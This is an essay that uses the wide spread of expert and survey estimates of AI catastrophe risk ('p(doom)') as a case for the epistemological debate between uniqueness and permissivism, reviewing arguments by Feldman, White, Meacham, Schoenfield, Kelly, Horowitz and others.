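# Epistemic uniqueness, permissivism and the spread of p(doom) estimates

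## How far apart the estimates are, and the philosophical question they raise

"P(doom)" is a person's probability that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Informed people give figures from near 0% to above 99%, with scientists who have long careers in the field at both ends. This spread bears on an old dispute in epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief. Some epistemologists defend uniqueness, the thesis that a body of evidence makes at most one attitude towards a claim rational. Permissivists hold that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one. If uniqueness is true, people who have the same evidence but give different probabilities for the same outcome cannot all be fully rational, though they might be if permissivism is true.

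### Public estimates

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, is at the top of the range, though his exact figure varies by source. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives 99% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 99.9%, and *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives 99.99%. None of them specifies a time frame. The figures differ by less than one percentage point, but they imply very different chances of avoiding catastrophe: one in 100, one in 1,000 and one in 10,000.

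Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and former head of AI research at Meta, is at the bottom of the range. Field describes his probability as effectively zero, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists it as below 0.01%. That figure is more precise than LeCun's own statements. According to Scribner, he regards any number as a wild guess but thinks doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust." Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) reported that he called fears of extinction wrong and "extremely destructive" in May 2026.

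Several of the best-known figures lie between 10% and 25%. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at the AI company Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend), wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans. He put the probability at ">10% within the next decade", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Most public estimates don't include both an outcome and a time span, as his does. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI, repeated his figure of 10% to 20% on CNN in August 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives the outcome as human extinction, with no date. Hinton added, in remarks quoted by Scribner, that anybody who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess."

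Other speakers describe the outcome in vaguer terms, which could cover both human extinction and a catastrophe with survivors. Asked for his p(doom) in September 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", as Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) reported. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes his earlier estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human ...". It also quotes Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, who in 2023 gave a 20% probability "that it turns out catastrophic".

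### Surveys

Famous people's estimates are a poor sample, since extreme views attract attention. The latest large survey of AI researchers with published answers about human extinction is from October 2023. The research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published in six leading venues and received 2,778 responses. It repeated the survey in 2024, but its *FAQ* still lists those results as coming soon. The 2023 answers are now three years old and predate most of the recent advances in AI.

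Respondents received different versions of the extinction question. The most general version asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the species. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high numbers. Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. Across the wordings, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

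Two smaller exercises are more recent. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* collects answers from 59 people who attended a summit on existential risk in 2026. They were self-selected, and most had presumably already concluded that the risk was worth devoting their careers to. Even so, their answers ran from 5% to 95%, with the middle half between 14% and 50%. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts made in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts. The institute asked about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, with separate questions for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030.

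| Who answered | Outcome | Time span | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment from AI advances | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome | 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same outcome, from human inability to control AI | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% |
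| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe that kills over 10% of people | By 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same outcome | By 2100 | 10% |

In the 2023 results, researchers asked about extinction through loss of control over AI gave a higher median probability than those asked about extinction from AI advances in general. The first cannot be more probable than the second, because it is one way the second could happen. AI Impacts assigned the versions of the question at random, so a difference between the groups is an unlikely explanation. The wording seems to have affected the answers, which suggests that such estimates are not very firm.

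Kauk asked 241 AI language models the general question from 2023 and found far closer agreement. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks these are unlikely to be independent judgments. The models plausibly reproduce an average of what people have written, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

### Genuine and apparent disagreement

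Two people can give different numbers without disagreeing about anything. In *Reasonable Religious Disagreements* (2007), Richard Feldman distinguishes genuine disagreements, in which one person affirms a proposition that another denies, from merely apparent ones. In one of his examples, two people argue over whether John went to the bank, but they may agree on every fact about where he went, because one means a financial institution and the other a riverside.

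"Doom" is ambiguous in much the same way. Some speakers mean that every human dies. Others include the collapse of civilization, or a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems. How much this matters is clear from a comment that the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris left on the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*. He put the probability of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He also said that he mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks that literal extinction within 300 years is about 25% likely if a takeover happens. Multiplying the two gives

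0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09.

A person could report a p(doom) of 35% or 9% without any change of opinion, depending on what the questioner meant.

The summit attendees had the same trouble with a question meant to be specific. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment need not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. The question also did not mention AI, and one respondent placed most of the probability on indirect routes such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

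Time spans and conditions can change an estimate as much as definitions can. The expert panel's median forecast for a catastrophe was 0.08% by 2030 under slow progress and 10% by 2100 under rapid progress, a 125-fold difference for the same outcome. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board in September 2026, expects humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if developers build it without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die. Someone who expects better alignment methods to arrive in time could agree with this conditional claim and still have a low p(doom).

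Differences in the outcome and time period being estimated probably explain much of the spread in the middle of the range. Hubinger's figure of over 10% for extinction within a decade is compatible with another person's 40% for lasting loss of control by 2100. But the 1,321 researchers all answered the same question, with the same wording, and their answers still covered most of the scale. They may have read "severe disempowerment" differently, though it is hard to believe that this alone separates 0% from 70%. No reasonable definition of doom would reconcile Yampolskiy's estimate with LeCun's.

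### The question that remains

Suppose two people agree to discuss one outcome, say AI causing human extinction before 2100. They talk at length and share all their evidence and reasoning, but one ends up giving it a probability of 2% and the other 50%. Can both be rational?

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, so the two people have credences of 0.02 and 0.5. A person's total evidence is everything they have that bears on whether the proposition is true. The question is hard only when both people have the same evidence. Feldman illustrates this with Early and Late, who both hear a forecast of rain on the six o'clock news. Early goes to bed, while Late stays up and hears a revised forecast of a dry day. In the morning they disagree about the weather, and both are reasonable because their evidence differs. Their disagreement becomes puzzling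 only if it continues after Late tells Early about the revision. Feldman therefore concentrates on epistemic peers, people who are roughly equal in intelligence, reasoning ability and background information, and who have shared their evidence in a full discussion.

"Rational" also needs a definition. In this dispute, an attitude is rational if the evidence adequately supports it. Feldman sets aside two looser senses of the word, one in which a generally sensible person counts as reasonable even during a lapse, and another in which any belief free of obvious blunders counts. He also sets aside practical benefit. A hostage may be more likely to survive if he believes he will go free, but that benefit isn't evidence that he will.

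A belief can be rational in this sense and still be false. Feldman points out that people in ancient times may have been justified in believing that the Earth is flat. Likewise, if AI does cause human extinction, a credence of 2% may still have been rational on the evidence of 2026, just as a forecaster who gave rain a 2% chance may have judged the data well even though it rained.

### Uniqueness and permissivism

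Feldman introduced the Uniqueness Thesis in his essay on religious disagreement. Part of it is that a body of evidence "justifies at most one attitude toward any particular proposition." He recognises three attitudes: believing the proposition, disbelieving it and suspending judgment. The thesis therefore applies to probabilities only with a rule for translating them into attitudes. On most such rules, a person at 2% and a person at 8% both disbelieve that AI will cause extinction. Their estimates then don't conflict under Feldman's thesis, although one is four times the other.

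Roger White gave the thesis a wider form in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). He described himself as following Feldman, although his own paper came out two years earlier. In White's version, a person's total evidence fixes a unique rational doxastic attitude towards any proposition. Doxastic attitudes include credences as well as beliefs, as *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* states, so White's version applies directly to estimates of AI risk. If White is right, 2% and 8% cannot both be rational on the same total evidence, and neither can 2% and 3%. His version is much more demanding than Feldman's, which recognises only three attitudes, because a credence can be any number between 0 and 1.

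Permissivists deny uniqueness, some more strongly than others. Extreme permissivists think that the same evidence can allow both belief and disbelief. Two paleontologists with identical evidence might both be rational even if one believes that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs and the other believes that it did not. Moderate permissivists accept only a narrower range. They might allow forecasters with the same data to give a flood a probability of 10% or 15%, but not 90%.

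Permissivism can also be interpersonal or intrapersonal. Interpersonal permissivism holds that two people with the same evidence can rationally differ, even if each has only one rational choice. If Ann gives great weight to simple theories and Ben gives less, the only rational estimate might be 10% for Ann and 15% for Ben. Intrapersonal permissivism goes further and holds that a single person can have several rational options, so Ann could rationally settle on either 10% or 15%. This distinction is independent of the size of the range, so a permissivist can be moderate about the size and still think that one person may choose freely within it.

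Uniqueness is a claim about every body of evidence and every proposition, so a single permissive case refutes it. Its defenders must explain away each example that permissivists produce, and *New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* describes three ways to do so. Defenders could say of the pair at 2% and 50% that one person has evidence the other lacks. They could also say that the evidence supports a single imprecise credence, represented by a range of probabilities, and that each person has wrongly picked one point in that range. Or they could say that one person has misjudged the evidence. Permissivists need a case in which none of these replies is plausible. Even if they find one, in religion or paleontology for example, it will not settle whether the evidence about AI is also permissive, or permissive enough to allow both 2% and 50%.

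## The case that evidence allows only one rational credence

Criminal investigations seem likely to include permissive cases. Feldman imagines a detective who has strong and equally good evidence against two suspects, Lefty and Righty, and knows that only one could be guilty. Since she could build a good case against either man, it may seem that she can reasonably believe whichever she likes, and that a second detective with the same file could reasonably believe the opposite.

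### Equal evidence on both sides

Feldman thinks the detective should suspend judgment. Only one man can be guilty, so evidence that Lefty is guilty is also evidence that Righty is innocent, and the two sets of evidence cancel out. If she believes that Lefty did it, she can infer that Righty did not, so she can't also regard Righty's guilt as a reasonable conclusion. Even if she reads Lefty's file first and reasonably concludes that he is guilty, she must give up that belief after reading Righty's.

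This seems right about the detective, but it only weakly supports uniqueness. Her evidence is perfectly balanced, so a credence of 0.5 in each man's guilt is the obvious answer, and permissivists can accept it. The cases most likely to be permissive involve different kinds of considerations with no common scale for weighing them.

Feldman also considers a case like that, in which Lefty has embezzled money from the firm and the detectives suspect Righty of an affair. One detective thinks embezzlement is the better sign of guilt, and the other thinks the affair is. Feldman replies that if they have reasons for these weightings, they can discuss them and find out which factor matters more. If they don't, they have no good reason for their conclusions either. He says the same about deeper differences in starting points, such as a scientific or a religious worldview. Once a full discussion has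 brought these into the open, each person needs a reason to prefer their own. Without one, they are like travelers at a fork in the road that their map doesn't show. They have to choose, and either choice is reasonable, but they shouldn't believe that they have picked the right road. The demand for a reason behind every weighting is the doubtful step, since a chain of reasons has to stop somewhere.

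Perhaps the two sides never have quite the same evidence. A theist may have a strong sense that the arguments support God's existence, and an atheist an equally strong sense that they don't, and neither can share this insight with the other. Feldman compares them to two people with equally good eyesight who look out over a university quad. One seems to see the dean there, and the other sees nobody. Each is reasonable until they tell each other what they see. After that, he thinks, both should suspend judgment, because neither has grounds for blaming the other's eyes. His principle is that "evidence of evidence is evidence", so people who learn that someone else has an insight against their view gain some evidence against it, even if they can't share the insight. Neither side can just assume that the other has misjudged the matter, because a belief about who is the better judge also needs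 evidence, and they could share that evidence too.

Where thoughtful peers disagree about a hard question, Feldman recommends suspending judgment, and he admits that this threatens his own atheism. He doesn't think every disagreement should end this way. Someone who studies the evidence on astrology and comes away believing in it has made a mistake.

Feldman's example of the dean concerns what people should do once they discover a disagreement. Schoenfield (2014), in *Permission to Believe*, separates this from the question of whether two people with the same evidence can rationally reach different conclusions. A permissivist could accept everything Feldman says about the dean and still hold that they can.

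### Opposite verdicts, pills and universities

White's *Epistemic Permissiveness* addresses the second question. His main example is a juror who has studied the evidence against a defendant, Smith. According to an extreme permissivist, the juror might rationally believe either that Smith is guilty or that he is innocent. White objects that the evidence makes it rational to believe Smith is guilty only if it supports his guilt, and the same evidence cannot also support his innocence.

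Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, replies on behalf of permissive Bayesians. Bayesians represent a person's beliefs as probabilities and have a rule, conditionalization, for revising them. A person who learns E should give a claim A whatever probability they previously gave A on the supposition that E is true. Their prior is the set of probabilities they had before any evidence came in. Meacham suggests that total evidence E supports A relative to a prior P when

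P(A given E) > P(A).

A red light on a machine is evidence that the machine is working for someone who thinks the light signals normal operation, and evidence that it isn't for someone who thinks the light signals a fault. On any one prior, the same evidence can't support both guilt and innocence. Two priors could still give opposite results, and White's argument rules this out only if it assumes that just one prior is rational, which is what he set out to prove. The machine example isn't a permissive case, though, because people usually learn what a warning light means, so the two observers probably have different evidence.

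White next asks what would follow if the evidence allowed either verdict. The juror could weigh it carefully, or could take one of two pills at random, one causing belief in Smith's guilt and the other belief in his innocence. Both methods would produce a belief that the evidence allows, so White concludes that careful weighing would give the juror "no better chance of forming a true belief" than the pill. The juror might as well flip a coin or pick the more pleasant belief. White considers this absurd, and so thinks that the evidence cannot allow both verdicts.

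Meacham gives two replies to the coin objection. First, conditionalization forbids changing a credence without new evidence, so a juror who already has a view can't flip a coin to replace it. Second, there may be rules about how people should form beliefs as well as rules about which beliefs fit the evidence. Defenders of uniqueness face the same issue, because they too must decide whether a belief that fits the evidence perfectly is rational if brainwashing produced it. On truth, Meacham points out that evidence can mislead, so a juror with the only rational prior may still convict an innocent man. That is correct, but White's complaint was only that weighing the evidence ought to do better than a random pill, not that it should never be wrong. Schoenfield answers this complaint more directly, by arguing that jurors will expect their own way of weighing evidence to lead to the truth more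 often than the pill would.

White uses an example to argue against appeals of this kind to a person's epistemic standards, meaning their way of going from evidence to attitudes. A student is choosing between MIT and Berkeley, where people have the same evidence on some question but reach opposite conclusions because their standards differ. The student will adopt the standards of whichever university they attend, and then its conclusion. White argues that if both sets of standards are rational, choosing a university is like choosing a pill. An MIT graduate may be sure that MIT's standards lead to the truth, but would have been just as sure of Berkeley's after going there.

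The first of these arguments applies only to outright belief. Evidence can't support both guilt and innocence, but it doesn't follow that a juror's credence should be 0.70 rather than 0.72. The stories about pills and universities do apply to credences, but they are less persuasive when the credences are closer together. A pill that moved a juror from 0.70 to 0.72 would do little to hinder the pursuit of truth.

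### Arguments against small differences

White's argument about voting is aimed at moderate permissivists, who think that evidence allows only a narrow range of credences. Suppose that a juror in Smith's murder trial should vote guilty at a credence of 0.9 or above, and that the evidence allows anything from 0.88 to 0.92. A juror at 0.92 should vote to convict. But 0.88 would have been just as rational, and a juror at 0.88 should vote to acquit. White argues that the first juror should then have no qualms about letting Smith go, because an acquittal matches a credence that the evidence allows. He finds it grossly irresponsible to acquit someone you are confident is a murderer on those grounds.

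Meacham replies that White's argument relies on two incompatible ideas of what a person should do. On the usual view, people should choose whatever has the best expected result according to the credences they actually have. A juror with a credence of 0.92 must then convict, whatever other credences the evidence allowed. White's argument also assumes that people may act on a credence they could rationally have had but don't, which the usual view rejects. This answers the argument as White states it, but Smith's freedom could still depend on which of two equally rational credences a juror happened to settle on, which is uncomfortable.

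White's argument from new evidence concerns credences directly. Suppose that Ann and Ben have the same evidence about Smith, that Ann's credence in his guilt is 0.7 and Ben's is 0.5, and that both are rational. A new witness then testifies. The likelihood ratio of the testimony is how many times more probable it is if Smith is guilty than if he is innocent. Let it be 7/3. A person's odds are their credence in guilt divided by their credence in innocence, and conditionalization multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio:

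Ben: 0.5/0.5 × 7/3 = 7/3, a credence of 0.7.

Ann: 0.7/0.3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a credence of about 0.84.

Ann is supposed to move to 0.84. But she accepts that Ben's starting point was as rational as hers, and someone who started there would now rationally be at 0.7, the credence Ann already has. White asks why she can't rationally stay at 0.7. If she can, she is free to ignore testimony that is more than twice as likely if Smith is guilty as if he is innocent. Otherwise, permissivists have to explain why she must update from her own starting point when Ben's was just as rational.

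White can ask the same question whatever the size of the gap. If Ann begins at 0.52 and Ben at 0.50, testimony with a likelihood ratio of 13/12 moves Ben to 0.52 and Ann to about 0.54. Bayesians will answer that conditionalization ties Ann's new credence to her own old one. On Meacham's account, a Bayesian can choose credences freely only before any evidence arrives, and after that the prior and the evidence determine them. This gives Ann a rule to follow, but no reason to keep a prior that she regards as no more rational than Ben's. This is the hardest of White's arguments for a moderate permissivist to dismiss.

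White offered his arguments as support for uniqueness, not as proof of it. Several permissivists have also pointed out that the pills, the coin and the new testimony all involve one person who could go either way, so they may count only against intrapersonal permissivism. Even if each person has only one rational credence, it could be 0.7 for Ann and 0.5 for Ben.

### The usefulness of shared standards

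Dogramaci and Horowitz (2016), in *An Argument for Uniqueness About Evidential Support*, try to close this gap. They start from the fact that people constantly criticize some of each other's beliefs as stupid, paranoid or badly founded, and praise other beliefs as sensible. This practice encourages some ways of reasoning and discourages others. They assume that it helps people achieve their goals and ask how.

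Dogramaci and Horowitz propose that calling beliefs rational or irrational gets people to share one set of reliable rules, which makes it safe to rely on what others say. The practice must do more than promote consistency, because people also criticize fully consistent conspiracy theories. It must also do more than promote reliability, because many philosophers judge a clairvoyant's beliefs irrational if he has no idea that he has this power, even though the beliefs are usually true. If a rational colleague looks into Bob's office and reports that he is there, a listener who shares the colleague's rules would have concluded the same after looking. Rational people can therefore act as "epistemic surrogates" for each other, dividing up the work of collecting evidence and of reasoning. For example, people accept Fermat's Last Theorem because Andrew Wiles proved it, without checking the proof.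 If permissivism were true, a speaker could be perfectly rational and still hold a view that the listener would have rejected on the same evidence, so listeners would have to investigate a speaker's standards before trusting the speaker.

A permissivist might trust only people who share her standards while granting that some outsiders are rational. Dogramaci and Horowitz answer that she would then have to keep track of two groups, the rational and the trustworthy, and that it's unclear why she would bother to praise the outsiders. Another objection is that a looser standard would be easier to enforce, just as a company can more easily require khaki pants than a specific model and color. They reply that a specific pair of pants can be hard to find, but every credence is equally available. A very strict standard can also be useful even if hardly anyone meets it, as with a teacher who almost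 never gives an A+.

Dogramaci and Horowitz's answer to a third objection connects the two kinds of permissivism. The objection draws on William James's distinction between the goal of believing truths and the goal of avoiding errors. If people may weigh these goals differently, a bold person and a cautious one might rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. They reply that to call someone's belief rational is to be ready to adopt it on that person's word. Anyone who counts both conclusions as rational must therefore be willing to adopt either one, which is the intrapersonal permissivism that White attacked.

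Dogramaci and Horowitz's argument explains why people benefit from having similar standards, but it gives much less reason to think that the standards must be identical. A listener who would have given rain a probability of 0.60 loses very little by trusting a forecaster who gives it 0.62, and nobody would call the forecaster irrational. Dogramaci and Horowitz can say that full agreement would be slightly better, but such a small advantage is weak support for a claim about every body of evidence.

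Schoenfield (2019), in *Permissivism and the Value of Rationality*, responds to this argument by turning its question around. She asks why, if uniqueness is true, someone who wants accurate beliefs should want to be rational. She imagines a village whose people call a belief "rotional" if it fits the methods of forming beliefs that they expect to lead to accuracy. These methods exclude contradictions and require trust in experts, but they don't always single out one credence. For example, they don't distinguish 0.632 from 0.633 for the claim that it will rain in Honolulu next New Year's Day. A missionary then arrives with pills that give people the uniquely rational credence, and the village chief asks why that credence should be more accurate than the others the village's methods allow.

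The missionary can't reply that the rational credence is always the closest to the truth, since rational credences are sometimes badly wrong. She argues instead that perfectly rational people expect their own credences to be the most accurate, so everyone should expect the rational credence to be the most accurate. But people can be rational without being sure which credence is the rational one. Suppose a reliable source tells a woman that her credences are always within 0.1 of the rational ones but match them only a third of the time. If her credence is 0.6, she should take seriously the possibility that the rational one is 0.55 or 0.65. She may expect 0.6 to be the most accurate number without expecting the same of the rational credence, whatever it is.

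Schoenfield thinks permissivists can give a simpler answer. When they call a credence rational, they mean that it fits standards they expect to lead to accuracy, which explains why they want rational credences. She doesn't consider this argument conclusive and grants that defenders of uniqueness could treat the link between rationality and accuracy as a fact with no further explanation. Her reply leaves open how listeners should treat a rational speaker with different standards. *Permissive metaepistemology* addresses that problem with two permissivist accounts meant to explain both deference to others and the value of rational belief.

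### What fixes the right number

Defenders of uniqueness also need to say what makes one credence the right one. In her 2014 paper, Schoenfield considers the proposition that there are more than three hundred elephants. If uniqueness applies to credences, a person's evidence determines exactly one real number as the rational credence in that proposition. Sometimes a principle supplies the number. Someone who knows only that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. But there is no known chance in the elephant case, and general advice such as "infer to the best explanation" doesn't yield a number. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to find general principles that would, and Schoenfield judges that his project failed.

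The best-known candidate is the principle of indifference, under which people should divide their credence equally among possibilities when they have no reason to favor any of them. Meacham explains the main difficulty with an example from Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm, and nothing else is known about them. Spreading credence evenly over the possible lengths gives a probability of 1/2 that a given cube has a side of 1 cm or less. But a cube with a side of 1 cm or less has faces of 1 square centimeter or less, and the faces can be as large as 4 square centimeters, so spreading credence evenly over the possible areas gives 1/4.

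Meacham argues that the principle has three forms, none of them satisfactory. If it requires indifference over every quantity, it contradicts itself. If it allows people to choose a quantity, it no longer fixes one answer. If it names one quantity, such as length, the choice looks arbitrary. White has defended a version on which people should give two claims equal credence when they have no more reason to believe one than the other. Meacham objects that this settles nothing until White says when reasons are equal, which is the point in dispute for the cubes.

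Outright belief raises the same problem. Someone who has seen one black raven shouldn't believe that all ravens are black, while someone who has seen a great many perhaps should. Uniqueness implies that the belief becomes rational at an exact number of sightings. Schoenfield finds it hard to see how the general ability to reason well could reveal that this number is 28 and not 27.

Many defenders of uniqueness accept that such facts have no deeper explanation. Dogramaci and Horowitz do suggest that one can find the rational response to some evidence by asking what one would believe if one had it. But Ann and Ben would get different answers this way, and the method gives them no way to tell whose is right. Forrester (2023), in *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support*, argues that the burden of explanation falls instead on permissivists, who have no general account of when evidence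 is permissive, why it is, or how much it allows. If they say that the evidence against Smith allows any credence from 0.6 to 0.7, they have to explain why the range has those two endpoints.

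## The case that the same evidence can allow several credences

Permissivists usually begin with examples. Gideon Rosen's *Nominalism, Naturalism, Epistemic Relativism* (2001) gives a well-known example of paleontologists who disagree over what killed the dinosaurs. Rosen sees no need to assume that most of them are irrational, since "a careful review of the evidence does not guarantee consensus" even among thoughtful investigators. Jurors who sit through the same trial also reach opposite verdicts, and often neither side seems unreasonable.

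### Whether such people share their evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman has pointed out that people rarely share all their evidence. Jurors hear the same testimony, but each juror's past experience may affect what they should conclude from it. A juror who once saw an eyewitness identify the wrong man has a reason for doubt that the others lack. Two jurors could then rationally reach different verdicts even if uniqueness is true.

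Schoenfield gives two replies. First, she grants that different evidence explains some disagreements but doubts that it explains them all. Most of the evidence about the dinosaurs is in books and papers that every paleontologist can read, and where they grew up or buy their groceries hardly matters. Second, counting such things as evidence would make it hard to identify experts. People trust a paleontologist over a philosopher about dinosaurs because the paleontologist has more relevant evidence. If the layout of grocery stores in Ohio could be relevant, the philosopher might have more relevant evidence than the paleontologist.

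These replies work better for the paleontologists than for the jurors, whose experience of liars and police officers clearly bears on a verdict. People also readily call both paleontologists reasonable, but they may mean only that both are careful and well informed, one of the loose senses of the word that Feldman set aside. Rosen thinks that anyone who makes the stricter charge of unreasonableness should be able to name a principle that the other side rejects and that only a silly or perverse person would reject. A defender of uniqueness can answer that people sometimes misjudge the strength of evidence without breaking any principle that anyone could state. The examples make permissivism plausible, but permissivists also need to explain how the same evidence could lead two people to different rational conclusions.

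### Gaining truth and avoiding error

In *Evidence Can Be Permissive*, a reply to White, Thomas Kelly argues against uniqueness and suggests how the same evidence could allow several credences. He draws on James's two goals of believing truths and avoiding error. It would be irrational to care only about truth and believe everything, or to care only about avoiding error and believe nothing, but there may be several reasonable ways to balance the two goals.

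Horowitz, in *Epistemic Value and the "Jamesian Goals"*, illustrates the idea with an election. Two people have the same evidence, which on balance favors the Democrat. One has a credence of 0.7 in a Democratic win because she cares more about gaining truth, while the other has a credence of 0.6 because he cares more about avoiding error. Kelly suggests that people in this position can each accept the other's response as reasonable. He adds that, given the other person's goals, he might find any other response from that person unreasonable. He presents this as plausible but does not fully endorse it. He used to think the idea worked only for beliefs, but later decided that it works equally well for credences.

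Horowitz argues that it fails for credences. She compares the election to two friends in a diner, one of whom prefers salty food and the other sweet. Their preferences make it rational for one to order fries and the other ice cream. To see whether goals affect credences in the same way, she represents them with scoring rules, which measure how close a credence is to the truth. One common rule, the Brier score, gives a credence of x a penalty of (1 − x)² if the claim is true and x² if it is false. Someone whose credence is p therefore expects x to receive a penalty of

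p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x²,

which is smallest when x = p. The person at 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for staying there and 0.25 for moving to 0.7. Another common rule, the logarithmic score, is much harsher on confident errors, and its penalty grows without limit as a person's credence in a falsehood approaches 1. But under this rule too, the person at 0.6 expects to do better by staying (0.673) than by moving to 0.7 (0.696). A bold person and a cautious one might prefer different rules, but each would expect their present credence to be the most accurate.

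Rules with this property are called strictly proper, and under all of them, conditionalizing on new evidence gives the best expected score. Two people who conditionalize on the same evidence can end up at 0.7 and 0.6 only if they had different priors, regardless of their goals.

Allowing other scoring rules could rescue Kelly's argument, but these have strange results. Suppose the penalty is the distance from the truth, which is 1 − x if the Democrat wins and x if not. The person at 0.6 then expects a penalty of 0.48 for staying there and only 0.40 for becoming certain of a Democratic win, so she should become certain, even if she is about to learn more. Alternatively, both people could conditionalize, arrive at 0.65, and then adjust by 0.05 in opposite directions to suit their goals. Horowitz objects that this looks like going beyond the evidence.

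Her objection seems decisive against using goals to explain the gap between 0.7 and 0.6, if people should have the credence they expect to be most accurate. It has less force against using goals to explain differences in outright belief. Suppose that a true belief is worth 1, a false one is worth −c, and suspending judgment is worth 0. At a credence of 0.7, believing has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3c. This is positive for someone who sets c at 2 and negative for someone who sets it at 3, so the first should believe that the Democrat will win and the second should suspend judgment. Horowitz also leaves open whether people can rationally have different priors, which is the question a permissivist about credences most needs to answer.

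### Trusting one's own standards

Schoenfield's permissivism starts from such differences. She treats a person's epistemic standards as a function from evidence to attitudes, one the person is confident will produce high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. For a Bayesian, the standards are the prior probabilities. Schoenfield thinks several sets of standards are rational, but not all, and that they sometimes differ enough for one person to believe what another disbelieves.

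This gives her an answer to White's pill example. Sally is an atheist who thinks theism is just as rational on her evidence. Someone offers her a pill, chosen at random, that will make her either a theist or an atheist. If the pill changes only her belief, that belief may conflict with her standards, and she expects to do better by using those standards because she trusts them. If the pill changes her standards too, her belief will fit the new ones, but she doesn't now think those are as likely to lead her to the truth. So she should refuse both kinds of pill.

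White could ask why Sally trusts her own standards more than others that she considers equally rational. She can point to the problem of evil, or to the simplicity of a world without God, but her standards determine how much these considerations count. Schoenfield admits that Sally has no independent reason to trust her standards, but adds that a defender of uniqueness is no better off. He would have to rely on his own standards to prove that they are the only rational ones. If people needed independent proof of their most basic ways of reasoning, nobody could rationally believe much.

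The two positions aren't quite equal, as Schoenfield acknowledges in a note. A defender of uniqueness who has reasoned well about many other things can infer that he is generally good at judging rationally, and expect to be so here too. Sally can't argue this way, because she thinks that rationality alone doesn't lead people to the more accurate of the rational standards. If hers are more accurate, she is lucky. Schoenfield replies that permissivists already believe this, so it can't count as an argument against them. It is still uncomfortable for Sally to believe, since her only grounds for thinking that she was the lucky one, and not the theist, come from her own standards.

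### Beliefs that come from upbringing

Luck of this kind is more troubling when people learn where their standards came from. Many religious, moral and political beliefs depend on where a person grew up, and Schoenfield asks whether learning this should make people less confident. In her first case, Drug, a student solves a logic problem and then learns that her teacher flipped a coin and, if it landed tails, drugged her coffee. People who take the drug nearly always get such problems wrong. The student should clearly become less confident. She can't argue that she must have escaped the drug because her answer follows from the premises, since that argument relies on the reasoning in doubt. She has to judge her chances of being right as she would have before starting, when they were only about even.

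Schoenfield considers two principles that could explain this:

- **Rational Independence:** people should become much less confident in a conclusion if, setting aside their reasoning about it, they should see a significant chance that reaching it in their circumstances would be irrational.
- **Truth Independence:** people should become much less confident in a conclusion if, setting aside their reasoning about it, they should see a significant chance that it would be false.

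Both give the right verdict in Drug, since a drugged student reasons badly and also gets the wrong answer. They differ in a case called Community. A woman raised in a religious community has thought hard about the arguments and believes in God. She then learns that, with the same evidence, she would have become an atheist if she had grown up elsewhere. Schoenfield assumes that both conclusions are rational. The woman would then have had a rational belief wherever she grew up, so Rational Independence gives her no reason to lose confidence. Truth Independence does give her a reason, because once she sets aside her reasoning about religion, she has no view on whether God exists, but she knows that her community would have made her a believer whether or not God exists.

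Schoenfield rejects Truth Independence because it would also apply to people with no such history. She imagines a perfectly rational man who considers the same evidence while alone in a cave. He concludes that God exists, but recognizes that he could rationally have concluded the opposite. If he sets aside his reasoning, he has no grounds for expecting to reach the true conclusion rather than the false one. Truth Independence would therefore require him to give up his belief, although nobody influenced him. It would require the same of anyone in a case where both belief and disbelief are rational, so such cases could not exist. Schoenfield concludes that permissivists should reject the principle, and that in a permissive case, learning about your upbringing then gives you no reason to lose confidence in your belief.

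This argument works only for people who already accept permissivism. Someone who finds Truth Independence compelling can instead conclude that evidence never permits both belief and disbelief. The argument also helps only people who regard the alternatives to their view as equally rational. A believer who thinks atheists have misjudged the evidence can't use it to dismiss worries about her upbringing.

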